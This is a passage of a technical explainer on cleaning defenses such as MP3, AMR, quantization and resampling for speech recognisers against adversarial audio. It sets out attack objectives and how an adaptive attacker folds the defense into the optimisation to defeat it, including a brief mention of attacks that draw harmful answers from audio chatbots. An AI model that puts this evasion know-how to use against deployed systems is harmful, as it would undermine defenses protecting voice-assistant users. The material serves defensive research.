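# Compression, resampling and filtering as defenses for speech recognition against adversarial audio

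## Speech recognisers, adversarial audio and the idea of cleaning the input

Adversarial audio is sound that an attacker has altered so that a speech recogniser, a system that turns audio into text, transcribes it wrongly. The attacker adds a faint signal, called the perturbation and written δ (delta), to an ordinary recording x to produce the altered recording x + δ. A listener hears the original words, perhaps with some background noise, but the recogniser may produce a completely different sentence. A targeted attack succeeds only if the transcript is a phrase the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack only has to cause errors.

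One family of defenses leaves the recogniser alone and processes the audio first. The defender can compress the audio to MP3 and decompress it, round the sample values more coarsely, lower the sampling rate and raise it again, filter out some frequencies, or rebuild the speech from a reduced description. Each such step is a transformation, written g, meant to destroy the perturbation and preserve the words. These defenses are appealing partly because they require no retraining and take little computing time. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) timed five transformations and found that they took between 0.001 and 0.781 seconds per clip, compared with 2.54 seconds for the recogniser itself.

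Whether the hope is reasonable depends on how attackers find perturbations, which in turn depends on what happens inside a recogniser.

### From samples to text

A digital recording is a list of integers. The recorder measures air pressure at regular intervals, 16,000 times a second (16 kHz) for most speech research, and rounds each measurement to a 16-bit value between −32,768 and 32,767. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* explains that capturing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, so 16 kHz audio carries no frequency above 8 kHz. A four-second clip contains 64,000 integers, and an attacker who can edit the file can change every one of them slightly.

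Most recognisers don't work on the integers directly. They cut the signal into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one every 10 milliseconds, and apply a Fourier transform to each frame to get the energy at each frequency. A bank of filters then pools these energies into perhaps 80 or 128 bands, spaced along the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception:

mel(f) = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700)

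On this scale the step from 200 to 300 Hz is about 119 mels and the step from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz about 20, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies, where vowels differ, and wide at high ones. The recogniser then takes the logarithm of the value in each band, which gives the log mel spectrum. Some systems also compute mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) from this spectrum, a more compact summary that mostly reflects the shape of the speaker's vocal tract. DeepSpeech, the recogniser in most of the early attack research, uses MFCCs.

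A neural network then turns the frames into probabilities. For each frame, DeepSpeech outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a "blank" symbol. Fifty frames a second is far more frames than anyone speaks letters, so connectionist temporal classification (CTC) collapses the output by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the word "dinner" to show why the blank is necessary. Merging repeats alone would give "diner", but a blank between the two n's keeps them separate.

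Many frame-by-frame sequences collapse to the same phrase. The phrase's probability is the sum of their probabilities, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, so a low loss means that the network assigns the phrase a high probability. To produce a transcript, the system has to search for the best phrase. Greedy decoding picks the most likely symbol in each frame and collapses the result. Beam search tracks many candidates at once and usually works better.

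Newer recognisers use different components. OpenAI's Whisper represents a 30-second window as 3,000 frames of log mel features and reduces these to 1,500 vectors. Its decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the audio and the text so far. HuBERT, a model of the same class as wav2vec 2.0, applies learned filters to the raw samples instead of computing a spectrum, and produces one vector per 20 milliseconds. In all of these designs, every step from the raw samples to the loss has a usable derivative, so a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters, can compute how the loss would change if any one of those 64,000 integers went up or down a little.

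The standard score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions that separate the transcript from the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the reference has 13 words and the transcript has six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the WER is 10/13, or 76.9%. Because insertions count, WER can exceed 100%. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on letters, but definitions differ slightly. Hussain and colleagues divide by the length of the longer string, which caps CER at 100%.

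Baseline word error rates (WER) vary widely, which matters when reading the defense literature. Jurafsky and Martin give about 1.4% WER for good systems on clean audiobook speech from the LibriSpeech collection. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) measured DeepSpeech's WER without any attack at 3.05% on LibriSpeech and 27.5% on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings.

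### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Most early audio defenses were designed to stop the attack that Carlini and Wagner (2018) described in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech with full knowledge of its parameters and fed it the altered files without playing them through a loudspeaker or recording them with a microphone. They counted an attempt as successful only if the transcript matched the target phrase exactly.

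Their method treats the search for δ as an optimisation problem:

minimise |δ|₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The term |δ|₂² is the energy of the perturbation, or the sum of the squared sample changes, and ℓ(x + δ, t) is the CTC loss for the target phrase t. The constant c sets how much weight the optimiser gives to producing that phrase relative to keeping the perturbation quiet. The constraint keeps the perturbation's peak under a loudness limit τ.

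Minimising peak loudness directly tends not to converge, because only the largest sample counts towards the peak and the optimiser oscillates around a solution without settling. Carlini and Wagner therefore start with a high limit τ, run gradient descent until they find a perturbation that works, then lower τ and continue, repeating this until they can find no solution under the new limit. One example took up to 5,000 gradient steps and roughly an hour on a consumer graphics card, or a few minutes each when the card processed ten at once.

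They took the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice and tried to make the recogniser transcribe each one as each of 10 randomly chosen wrong phrases. Every attempt succeeded. The mean relative loudness of the perturbations was −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. Each extra character in the target phrase added about 0.1 dB, and longer source recordings seemed to make the attack easier. Starting from classical music instead of speech raised the mean to −20 dB. Making the recogniser output nothing took less than −45 dB. Erasing speech evidently takes a much quieter perturbation than inventing it, which may be why a long recording helps, since the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit and reuse the rest.

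A single large step along the gradient works well on images but failed to produce target phrases here. The loss dropped at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the strong non-linearity of the MFCC computation and of the recurrent network that follows it. Targeted audio attacks therefore need a long optimisation.

Attack research has moved on from DeepSpeech to newer models. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) attacks wav2vec 2.0, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong, 2025) attacks Whisper, and *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) attacks audio language models, which are chatbots that take speech as input. The problem persists. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes Whisper as much better than its predecessors at coping with natural noise but still highly vulnerable to adversarial examples.

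### Two ways to state the size of a perturbation

Relative loudness compares peaks. It is the peak level of the perturbation minus the peak level of the recording, in decibels:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 · log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

A more negative value means a quieter perturbation. At −20 dB, the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's. Carlini and Wagner's mean of −31 dB corresponds to 2.8% of the recording's peak, and the ends of their interval, −15 and −45 dB, correspond to about 18% and 0.6%. Differences in decibels represent ratios, so adding 6 dB doubles the perturbation's peak and adding 15 dB multiplies it by 5.6.

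Other researchers limit the largest change to any single sample, measured in the same integer units as the recording. This limit is the L-infinity bound, written |δ|∞ ≤ ε. It does not depend on how loud the recording is, so converting it into relative loudness requires the recording's peak. For example, Hussain and colleagues used a bound of 400 for their one untargeted attack. In a recording that peaks at 8,000, a perturbation that reaches this bound has a relative loudness of 20 · log₁₀(400/8,000), or −26 dB. In a recording that fills the whole 16-bit range, its relative loudness is −38 dB. Two papers can therefore report the same ε for quite different attacks if their recordings differ in volume.

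Both measures depend only on the peak of the sound. A single click and a continuous hiss with the same peak get the same score, so neither measure is enough to determine what a listener would notice.

### Where the idea of cleaning came from

The idea of cleaning the input began with images. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) observed in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* that natural pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible bitmaps. A classifier learns to behave sensibly in that part, but its training doesn't constrain what it does elsewhere. They supposed that adversarial perturbations push a picture out of that part. Since the training pictures had all been through JPEG compression, compressing the altered picture again might pull it back.

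JPEG compression partly reversed the effect of small perturbations. The classifier gave its top label a mean probability of about 0.6 on clean pictures. A perturbation of one brightness step out of 255 cut that label's probability to below 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. Compression recovered almost nothing when the perturbations were five or ten steps, which were still barely visible. They concluded that JPEG was "far from a solution".

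Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used the idea differently, to detect adversarial images. They squeezed an image by reducing its colour depth or smoothing neighbouring pixels, which maps many slightly different inputs onto one and leaves an attacker fewer degrees of freedom. They ran the classifier on the original and squeezed versions and rejected the input if the predictions differed by more than a threshold. Against attacks that did not account for the squeezing, this detected 98% of adversarial examples on handwritten digits and 85% on two harder image collections, with around 5% false alarms.

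Both techniques have audio counterparts. MP3 compression corresponds to JPEG, coarser sample values to reduced colour depth, and a moving median or average to spatial smoothing. By 2018 several groups had tried these audio versions, including Yang and colleagues, who say they took their transformations from the image literature.

### Why it ought to work

The argument for cleaning has three premises: the perturbation is brittle, speech is not, and the attacker has not planned for the processing.

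The adversarial examples are brittle because of how the attack ends. Whenever Carlini and Wagner's optimiser finds a perturbation δ that works, they tighten the limit on its loudness and continue until they can find nothing quieter that works. This leaves the final signal at the edge of the region that yields the target phrase, so a small change in almost any direction the optimiser didn't allow for can move it outside. Carlini and Wagner report that trivial modifications undo these minimal examples, as does random noise too weak to disturb ordinary recordings.

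Carlini and Wagner also refined this attack. The CTC loss keeps falling as the network grows more certain of letters it already has right, so some of the optimisation is wasted on those letters. In a second stage, they replaced it with a loss that stops falling once the target character is more probable than the others, which reduced the mean relative loudness from −31 to −38 dB. But the new examples were reliable only against greedy decoding. With beam search, the same audio often gave a phrase that resembled the target without matching it. Changing how the recogniser searched the same probabilities was therefore often enough to break the attack without altering the recording.

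Some of the brittleness also comes from the scoring, which requires an exact match on the whole phrase, so one wrong letter turns success into failure. Hussain and colleagues give an example in which the target was "browse to evil dot com" and the filtered recording was transcribed as "srown to withe cot gom". By the exact-match rule, the filter defeated the attack. But the transcript contains nothing of the speaker's actual sentence, which was about not knowing what someone was talking about, so most of the perturbation's effect had survived.

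Brittleness therefore seems to be a property of perturbations minimised for an exact goal, and there is no reason to expect it of adversarial signals in general. Two results support this reading. Dziugaite and colleagues took the change that JPEG compression had made to each adversarial image, shuffled it randomly across the pixels, and added the shuffled version instead. The images stayed adversarial, so a small random change was not enough to undo these perturbations, which came from a single step of fixed size and had not been minimised. More recently, *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* tested perturbations against audio language models, applying the transformations afterwards without recomputing the perturbations. Under AAC compression at 128 kilobits per second, the attack still succeeded 65.2% and 69.6% of the time on two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni. Resampling to 8 kHz reduced the success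 rate further, to between 13.0% and 43.5% across three models. That attack aimed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot, which plausibly leaves more room for error than an exact transcript does.

The premise that speech survives mild processing is easier to accept, since telephone networks pass only frequencies below 4 kHz and people still understand each other. For recognisers, it holds within limits. In *ADAGIO*, Das and colleagues (2018) ran unattacked Common Voice recordings through MP3, and DeepSpeech's WER rose from 36.9% to 40.0%. With AMR, a codec designed for speech, it rose to 48.8%. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a short median filter left the Common Voice WER almost unchanged (27.5% before, 27.0% after), but rounding every sample to a multiple of 1,024 raised it to 62.4%. The defender has to find a transformation strong enough to disrupt the perturbation but weak enough to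 preserve the words, and one may not exist for every recogniser and every attack.

### Recovery and detection

Cleaning can serve two purposes, and they need different amounts of success.

In recovery, the system transcribes the cleaned audio and uses the result, which works only if cleaning restores the original words. In tests by Das and colleagues, MP3 compression stopped the attack, but much of what the speaker said was still lost. On attacked recordings, it cut the rate of successful target phrases from 92.45% to zero, but the WER was still 78.0%, nearly double the 40.0% that the same recogniser managed on MP3-compressed audio without an attack. The transcription still failed, but for a voice assistant this is a real improvement because a garbled command is less dangerous than a malicious one.

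Detection asks for less. The system transcribes the audio twice, once as received and once after cleaning, and raises an alarm if the transcripts disagree. Rajaratnam and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, use the simplest rule, under which any mismatch counts as an attack. Hussain and colleagues soften it. With C for the recogniser and x now for whatever audio arrives, they flag the input if

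CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > threshold

A cleaned transcript as garbled as "srown to withe cot gom" can still reveal an attack, because it only has to differ from the original transcript by more than the threshold. This method requires a second pass through the recogniser. It also causes some false alarms, because processing changes the transcripts of ordinary recordings a little too, especially those the recogniser already transcribed poorly. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the area under the detection curve (AUC), which is 1 for a detector that separates adversarial from ordinary audio perfectly and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

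Detection works best against targeted attacks. The target phrase usually has nothing to do with the spoken one, so the transcript changes completely when the perturbation fails. An untargeted attack may only scramble the words, and a change from one scrambled transcript to a slightly different one is less noticeable. Hussain and colleagues found the untargeted attack the hardest of their four to detect.

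### Attackers who know about the cleaning

Unlike the other two premises, the premise that the attacker has not planned for the processing is an assumption about a person, and the defender cannot control whether it holds.

A non-adaptive attacker computes the perturbation against the recogniser alone, without knowledge of the transformation. The detection rates in *Feature Squeezing* and the zero attack success rate in *ADAGIO* were measured against such attacks. An adaptive attacker works against the transformation and the recogniser together. To defeat recovery, the attacker replaces ℓ(x + δ, t) in the objective with ℓ(g(x + δ), t), so that the optimiser searches for a perturbation that yields the target phrase after cleaning. Detection is somewhat harder to evade, because the attacker needs the target phrase both with and without cleaning, so the objective has to contain both losses.

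Once the attacker includes g in the objective, the reason for expecting δ to be brittle under g no longer applies. The optimiser still makes δ as small as it can, but δ now ends up at the edge of the set of perturbations that survive g. If the search succeeds, δ works under g by construction, though it may well be fragile under some other transformation. In the paper that introduced the attack, Carlini and Wagner did this for MP3 compression and for random noise, but the perturbations had to be louder.

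Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they had left robustness to adaptive attackers for later work, but argued that squeezing would complicate the attacker's task. Hussain and colleagues warned that testing only against non-adaptive attackers gives "a false sense of security".

Cleaning could still help against an adaptive attacker if it removes a part of the signal that the attack depends on, so that any perturbation that survives has to be louder or has to change the sound of the speech itself. But the transformation might only spoil the gradients. Rounding, for instance, is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero and gives the optimiser no direction to move in, even if a quiet perturbation that survives the rounding exists. This is gradient masking, in which the defense hides the useful gradients without removing the inputs that fool the model. Both cases can produce an attack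 success rate near zero in an experiment, and the practical way to tell them apart is to attack again with a better method of getting gradients through the transformation g.

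## MP3, AAC and speech codecs as a defense

A codec consists of an encoder, which converts audio into fewer bits, and a decoder, which turns those bits back into samples. A defender encodes and decodes the incoming audio before passing it to the recogniser. MP3 and AAC, designed mainly for music, use a model of human hearing to save bits where listeners would not notice the loss. AMR and G.729, designed for telephone calls, model the speaker's vocal tract and transmit the settings of that model. Opus can use either approach.

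### Inside an MP3 encoder

As Brandenburg explains in *MP3 and AAC Explained*, an MP3 encoder first uses a filter bank to split the signal into 32 frequency bands. A modified discrete cosine transform (MDCT), a relative of the Fourier transform, then divides each band into 18 finer ones. This gives 576 numbers, called spectral lines, for every block of 576 samples. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, each line covers about 14 Hz and each block lasts 36 milliseconds. For sudden sounds, the encoder switches to shorter blocks with coarser frequency resolution.

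Next, the encoder estimates how much error it can add to each part of the spectrum before a listener would notice. The estimate relies on masking, in which one sound makes a weaker sound inaudible when the two are close in time and frequency. Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues give the usual working figures in *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio*. Within one narrow band of hearing, noise has to be about 30 dB weaker than a pure tone to go unnoticed, but only about 6 dB weaker than another noise. Masking also continues after a loud sound stops, strongly for about 10 milliseconds and weakly for up to 100 or 200. The encoder uses these effects to set a masking threshold for each band in each block.

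The loss happens in the rounding that follows. The encoder replaces each spectral line with an integer i, and the decoder turns the integer back into the value

v = i^(4/3) · s

where s is a scale that the encoder sets for each band. The available values are 0, s, 2.5s, 4.3s and so on, with growing gaps between them: the 10th and 11th lie at 21.5s and 24.5s. Loud lines therefore get larger errors than quiet ones, which suits the ear because loud sounds mask more.

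Finally, the encoder writes the integers in a Huffman code, which gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones. This entropy coding is lossless, so it does not itself change a perturbation, but it determines how many bits a given rounding needs. The encoder finds the scales with two nested loops. The inner loop counts the bits and coarsens the rounding of the whole block until the code fits the bit limit. The outer loop compares the rounding error in each band with the masking threshold, makes the rounding finer in any band where the error is too large, and runs the inner loop again. Sometimes no setting satisfies both the bit limit and the threshold, so the encoder has to stop early and may set some lines to zero, usually at high frequencies.

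The MPEG standard defines the file format and the decoder but not the encoder. Brandenburg points out that a program with no model of hearing could still produce valid MP3 files. "MP3 compression" therefore covers many different transformations, and a result from one encoder at one setting may not hold for other encoders or settings.

### How AAC, AMR and Opus differ

AAC has the same basic design as MP3 but improves its components. It uses up to 1,024 spectral lines instead of 576, a single switched MDCT instead of the two-stage filter bank, and a tool that shapes the rounding error over time, which particularly helps with speech at low bit rates. Brandenburg estimates that AAC needs about 30% fewer bits than MP3 for the same quality. As a defense, AAC should affect a perturbation in much the same way as MP3.

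AMR is a different kind of machine. The specification from the mobile-telephony standards body 3GPP, 3GPP's *Mandatory Speech Codec speech processing functions AMR speech codec; Transcoding functions* (1999), takes in 8,000 samples a second and handles them in frames of 20 milliseconds, or 160 samples. For each frame the encoder fits a filter that imitates the resonances of the vocal tract. It then looks for an input to that filter, called the excitation, of the form

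u(n) = g₁ · v(n) + g₂ · c(n)

Here v is a stretch of earlier excitation repeated at the speaker's pitch, c contains a small number of pulses at permitted positions, and g₁ and g₂ are gains. The encoder tries candidate excitations and keeps the one that produces speech closest to the real speech. It gives less weight to errors near the vocal tract's resonances, where the speech masks them. Each encoded frame takes 95 to 244 bits, depending on which of eight bit rates is in use, compared with 2,080 bits for the original samples.

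AMR can weaken a perturbation in two ways. Audio is first downsampled to 8 kHz, which removes everything above 4 kHz. The codec then preserves the rest of the perturbation only to the extent that it changes the fitted filter, the pitch or the pulses. An experiment that applies AMR to 16 kHz audio therefore tests resampling and speech modelling together, and its result cannot separate their effects.

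Opus combines a speech codec based on linear prediction, the same principle as AMR's filter, with a music codec based on the MDCT. It covers a range from narrowband speech at 6 kilobits per second to stereo music at 510, according to *RFC 6716*, the IETF standard that defines it. Opus can behave much like AMR at low rates and more like AAC at high rates, so how it processes a perturbation depends heavily on the bitrate.

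### Constant and variable bit rate

With a constant bit rate, every second of audio gets the same number of bits, so complicated passages are rounded more coarsely than simple ones, although MP3 can save unused bits from simple blocks for harder ones. With a variable bit rate, the encoder aims for steady quality and varies the number of bits to suit the audio. MP3 and Opus support both modes. Each of AMR's eight rates has a fixed frame size, whatever the frame contains.

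The choice between constant and variable bitrate should affect how well compression works as a defense. A noisy perturbation adds information for the encoder to encode. At a constant bitrate, the perturbation and the speech share a fixed number of bits, so both are rounded more coarsely. At a variable bitrate, the encoder can use extra bits to reproduce the perturbation along with the rest of the audio.

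The bit rate matters more. Brandenburg puts MP3's most efficient operating point at around 1.33 bits per sample, which is about 21 kilobits per second for single-channel speech at 16 kHz, compared with 256 kilobits per second uncompressed. MP3 at 128 kilobits per second is reasonable for stereo music, but it gives the same speech 8 bits per sample, which is very light compression.

### The psychoacoustic argument

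Das and colleagues give the usual reason for expecting codecs to work, but it rests on a mistaken account of what an encoder does with its masking threshold. They argue that codecs discard what people cannot hear, so compression should remove an inaudible adversarial perturbation and keep the speech.

The masking threshold limits the encoder's rounding error, but the encoder does not delete every sound below it. If a perturbation adds 0.3s to an empty spectral line, where s sets the quantizer's step size, the total rounds to zero and the perturbation disappears. But if speech had already put the line at 22.9s, the perturbation raises it to 23.2s, and the decoded value jumps from 21.5s to 24.5s, a change ten times larger than the perturbation. On most other loud lines, the same 0.3s would not change the decoded value. Rounding therefore removes a faint perturbation under loud speech in some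 places and exaggerates it in others. With more bits, s shrinks and the perturbation survives mostly intact, whether or not it is audible.

Encoders can also keep sounds that are too quiet for anyone to hear. The absolute threshold of hearing is the level below which nobody hears a sound even in silence. Brandenburg and colleagues explain that encoders usually ignore this threshold because the listener can turn up the volume. Commercial encoders instead assume a very low threshold, close to the rounding error of the original samples. They can therefore keep an inaudible perturbation in a pause between words, where no speech masks it.

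The encoder receives only the sum x + δ, with no information about which part is the speech x and which is the perturbation δ. It encodes any part of the perturbation that rises above the masking threshold as accurately as it encodes the speech. Carlini and Wagner's attack limits only the peak of the perturbation, which can still exceed the threshold during a quiet consonant or in a band where the speaker has no energy.

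A codec reliably adds its own error, as large as it can be without annoying a listener. That error may be enough to defeat a perturbation that barely works. This is the brittleness explanation again, and its predictions differ from those of the psychoacoustic argument. If compression worked by removing inaudible sound, it would restore the original words and leave audible perturbations alone. If it works by disrupting brittle perturbations, it should easily spoil exact target phrases but leave much of the damage to the transcript in place.

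### Stopping the phrase without recovering the words

Das and colleagues' experiment for ADAGIO, their interactive tool for attacking and defending DeepSpeech, fits the second prediction. For each of the first 100 test recordings in Common Voice, they picked five random phrases from the same collection and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make one adversarial file per phrase, 500 in total. They then compressed the files with AMR or MP3.

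| Processing | WER, no attack | WER, under attack | Target phrase produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 128.7% | 92.45% |
| AMR | 48.8% | 66.6% | 0% |
| MP3 | 40.0% | 78.0% | 0% |

AMR, like MP3, kept every target phrase out of the transcripts, but the attack still caused errors. After AMR, the attacked recordings had a WER 18 percentage points higher than ordinary ones, compared with 38 points after MP3. MP3 does better than this average in the example that Das and colleagues use to demonstrate the tool. There, the attack changes only the last word of a sentence, from "joanna" to "marissa", and MP3 restores the correct transcript. When the target is an unrelated sentence, the perturbation has to disturb the whole recording, and most of that disturbance evidently remains after compression.

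AMR removed more of the attack's effect than MP3 but did more harm to ordinary speech. On these figures, AMR would give a lower average WER than MP3 only if more than about 44% of recordings were adversarial. Both codecs reduced the attack's success rate to zero, so AMR has no advantage for a defender who worries about malicious commands rather than accuracy. Das and colleagues give no bit rate for either codec, so it is hard to say how severe the processing was.

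The attacker in this experiment did not know about the codec. Das and colleagues chose this condition, saying that an adaptive attack was too slow and often failed to converge.

### A one-step attack with audible noise

Untargeted attacks are a useful contrast because they don't need to make the recogniser output an exact phrase. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, attacked a recogniser built with the open-source toolkit ESPnet, which combines CTC with a decoder that writes the transcript character by character. They trained four copies on speech from VoxForge, a collection of volunteers' recordings. One copy was trained on uncompressed speech and the others on MP3 at 128, 64 and 24 kilobits per second. Andronic explains in the thesis behind the paper, *MP3 Compression as a Means to Improve Robustness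 against Adversarial Noise* (2020), that VoxForge was the only open collection recorded and released without compression.

The attack takes one step along the sign of the gradient:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

In this formula, x is the log mel features rather than the samples, J is the recogniser's loss, and ε was 0.3. Every feature moves by the same amount in whichever direction makes the transcript worse. MP3 compresses audio, so Andronic and colleagues had to turn the altered features back into a waveform, estimating the phase that mel features lack. On ordinary recordings, this reconstruction alone added 1.3 percentage points to the CER. They then compressed the adversarial audio at 24 kilobits per second and transcribed it.

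For the recogniser trained on uncompressed speech, the CER was 17.8% on the original recordings and 70.5% on the adversarial features. It fell to 62.2% after the features were converted to audio and to 57.4% after MP3 compression. Andronic and colleagues report relative reductions of 19 to 21% across the four models, but they compare the compressed audio with the adversarial features, so their figures include errors that the conversion to audio had already removed. Compared with the uncompressed adversarial audio, MP3 lowered the CER by 4.8 to 6.6 percentage points, a relative reduction of 8 to 10%. The transcripts remained useless, as the WER for the recogniser trained on uncompressed speech fell only from 100.1% to 94.5%, compared with 41.4% without an attack.

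Andronic's breakdown of the errors shows that the small gain came mostly from fewer insertions, which are characters the recogniser adds that nobody spoke. With compression, insertions fell from 24.4% to 19.1% of the reference length, while substitutions barely changed (29.4% to 28.8%) and deletions rose slightly (8.7% to 9.7%).

This perturbation was easy to hear. Andronic describes it as short bursts or cracks mixed with the voice, and in most files it had more power than the speech. After MP3 compression, the estimated noise had less power than the speech in most files. The psychoacoustic argument doesn't explain this drop, because it applies to sounds that listeners can't hear. The loss of bandwidth at low bit rates is a more likely cause. Andronic's spectrograms of ordinary speech at 24 kilobits per second show missing high frequencies and gaps in the middle of the spectrum, and compression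 would remove a perturbation at those frequencies however loud it was.

The recogniser trained on MP3 at 24 kilobits per second gained 5.2 points from compression at that bitrate, about the same as the others. It should have gained the most if compression helps by returning an input to the kind of data the model was trained on, an idea borrowed from work on JPEG.

MP3 compression had the opposite effect on speech with ordinary noise. Andronic and colleagues added white, pink and brown noise and overlapping voices to the recordings at six levels, and compression made the transcripts worse in every case. The fairest comparison is with noise that does similar damage. White noise as powerful as the speech gave a CER of 53.7%, which compression raised to 71.2%. With the noise 5 dB stronger, compression raised the CER from 66.2% to 78.7%. The adversarial audio started between those two, at 62.2%,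 but compression lowered its CER. So the adversarial perturbation owed some of its effect to its structure rather than its power, and compression partly disrupted that structure.

Another result in Andronic's thesis suggests that adversarial perturbations are easily disrupted. When the model trained on uncompressed speech transcribed adversarial audio made from the 64-kilobit recordings, its character error rate (CER) was 50.7% before any further compression, compared with 62.2% on its own adversarial audio. That difference is more than twice the improvement from applying MP3. Andronic discusses it as an effect of mismatched audio formats, but the perturbations seem to have come from the other model's gradients, and a perturbation fitted to one network often works less well on another.

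In the noise tests, compression also made recognition worse on nearly clean speech. Adding brown noise 30 dB below the speech barely changed the CER (17.9%, against 17.8% on the original recordings), but compressing those files raised it to 25.3%. This increase of 7.4 points is larger than the 4.8-point reduction that compression gave under attack. Training on compressed audio avoids most of the increase, since the model trained at 24 kilobits had a CER of 20.2% on unattacked recordings in its own format. As in ADAGIO, the attack was non-adaptive. It used each model's gradients but did not account for the compression applied afterwards.

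### Codecs as detectors

If compression spoils the target phrase without restoring the original words, it is more promising as a way to detect attacks. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2019), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Cloud-aided Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, proposed a detector that could sit in front of a commercial speech service without changing it. The detector works like Hussain and colleagues', with compression as the cleaning step. They tested it on DeepSpeech rather than on a cloud service, using 4,070 adversarial recordings made from Common Voice with Carlini and Wagner's attack, each with a 64-character target phrase. They compressed the recordings with MP3 at three bit rates and with G.729, an 8-kilobit-per-second telephone codec that works on the same principle as AMR.

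In the reported error rates, a clean recording is the "positive" case, so a false positive is an attack that the detector missed. All four versions of the detector missed 0.02% of the attacks, or about one file. The G.729 version raised false alarms on 4.6% of clean recordings, and the MP3 versions at 64, 96 and 128 kilobits per second did so on 10.7%, 4.9% and 5.1%, respectively.

MP3 at 128 kilobits per second changes 16 kHz speech very little, yet it exposed nearly every attack. This is strong evidence that these particular perturbations were brittle. The codec deserves little credit, since the attack on audio language models in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* mostly survived AAC at the same rate. The long target also made detection easier, because 64 unrelated characters leave a large difference between the transcripts. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the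 recogniser and its training but none of the defense, and left attackers who know about the defense to later work.

In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam and colleagues tested more codecs on a simpler system, a classifier that recognises single spoken commands. Their attack is a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It makes many slightly altered copies of a recording, keeps those that the classifier scores highest for the wrong word, and recombines them, for up to 500 rounds. They made 20 examples for each combination of original and wrong word in a set of 10 words, and mixed the resulting 1,800 examples with 1,800 ordinary recordings.

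They report precision, the share of alarms that were real attacks, and recall, the share of attacks that caused an alarm. Because there were as many attacks as ordinary recordings, these two figures also determine the share of ordinary recordings that caused a false alarm.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 93.7% | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| AAC | 95.0% | 81.2% | 4.3% |
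| Opus | 94.5% | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Speex | 93.7% | 88.5% | 6.0% |
| Band-pass filter | 97.3% | 40.6% | 1.1% |
| Panning and lengthening | 95.8% | 82.4% | 3.6% |
| Alarm if at least three of the six agree | 96.1% | 88.1% | 3.6% |
| Alarm if at least two of the six agree | 93.5% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Speex, an older internet-telephony codec of the same general type as AMR, detected the most attacks of any single method, and MP3 detected the fewest of the four codecs. In ADAGIO, too, the speech codec disrupted the perturbation more than MP3 did. The band-pass filter, which removes sound above and below the speech range, missed most attacks, so most of these perturbations must have worked through frequencies that speech also uses. Shifting the sound to one side of the stereo field and stretching it by 1%, which has no psychoacoustic basis, did as well as AAC or Opus. This result is hard to reconcile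 with the idea that codecs work because they are designed around what people can hear.

Combining the methods helped only a little. Flagging a recording when at least two of the six methods voted that it was adversarial raised recall from Speex's 88.5% to 91.2%, but it caused slightly more false alarms and required running the classifier seven times per recording. Rajaratnam and colleagues also tried more complex combinations, including decision trees trained on the classifier's output probabilities. The best of these reached 94.4% recall but lowered precision to 88.3%, with false alarms on 12.5% of ordinary recordings.

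Precision would be lower in everyday use, where attacks are rare. If one recording in a thousand were adversarial, the two-vote detector would still catch 91% of the attacks, but only about one in 70 of its alarms would be for an actual attack.

Rajaratnam and colleagues used ensembles because they expected an informed attacker to get past any single method and hoped that a more complex defense would hold up better. Their experiment could not test this, because the genetic algorithm queried the classifier without any of the six transformations in front of it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on images in which combining weak defenses did not produce a strong one.

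## Quantization, resampling, smoothing and filtering

A codec's effect on a perturbation is hard to predict because it depends on the encoder, the bit rate and the surrounding sound. Simpler transformations round the samples, discard some of them, blend neighbouring ones or weaken some frequencies. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how these affect a perturbation, and the results don't always support the usual reasons for using them.

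### The four operations

Quantization replaces each sample with the nearest multiple of a step q:

g(x)ᵢ = q · round(xᵢ / q)

Yang and colleagues used quantization steps of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 on 16-bit audio. Hussain and colleagues describe the same operation by the number of bits it keeps. A step of 256 keeps 8 of the 16 bits.

Downsampling lowers the sampling rate, usually from 16 to 8 kHz, and interpolation then fills in the missing samples to restore the original rate. Audio sampled at 8 kHz can only represent frequencies up to 4 kHz, so a good resampler filters out everything higher first. Dropping every second sample without this filter turns a 5 kHz tone into a 3 kHz tone, which moves the high-frequency part of a perturbation into the speech range instead of removing it.

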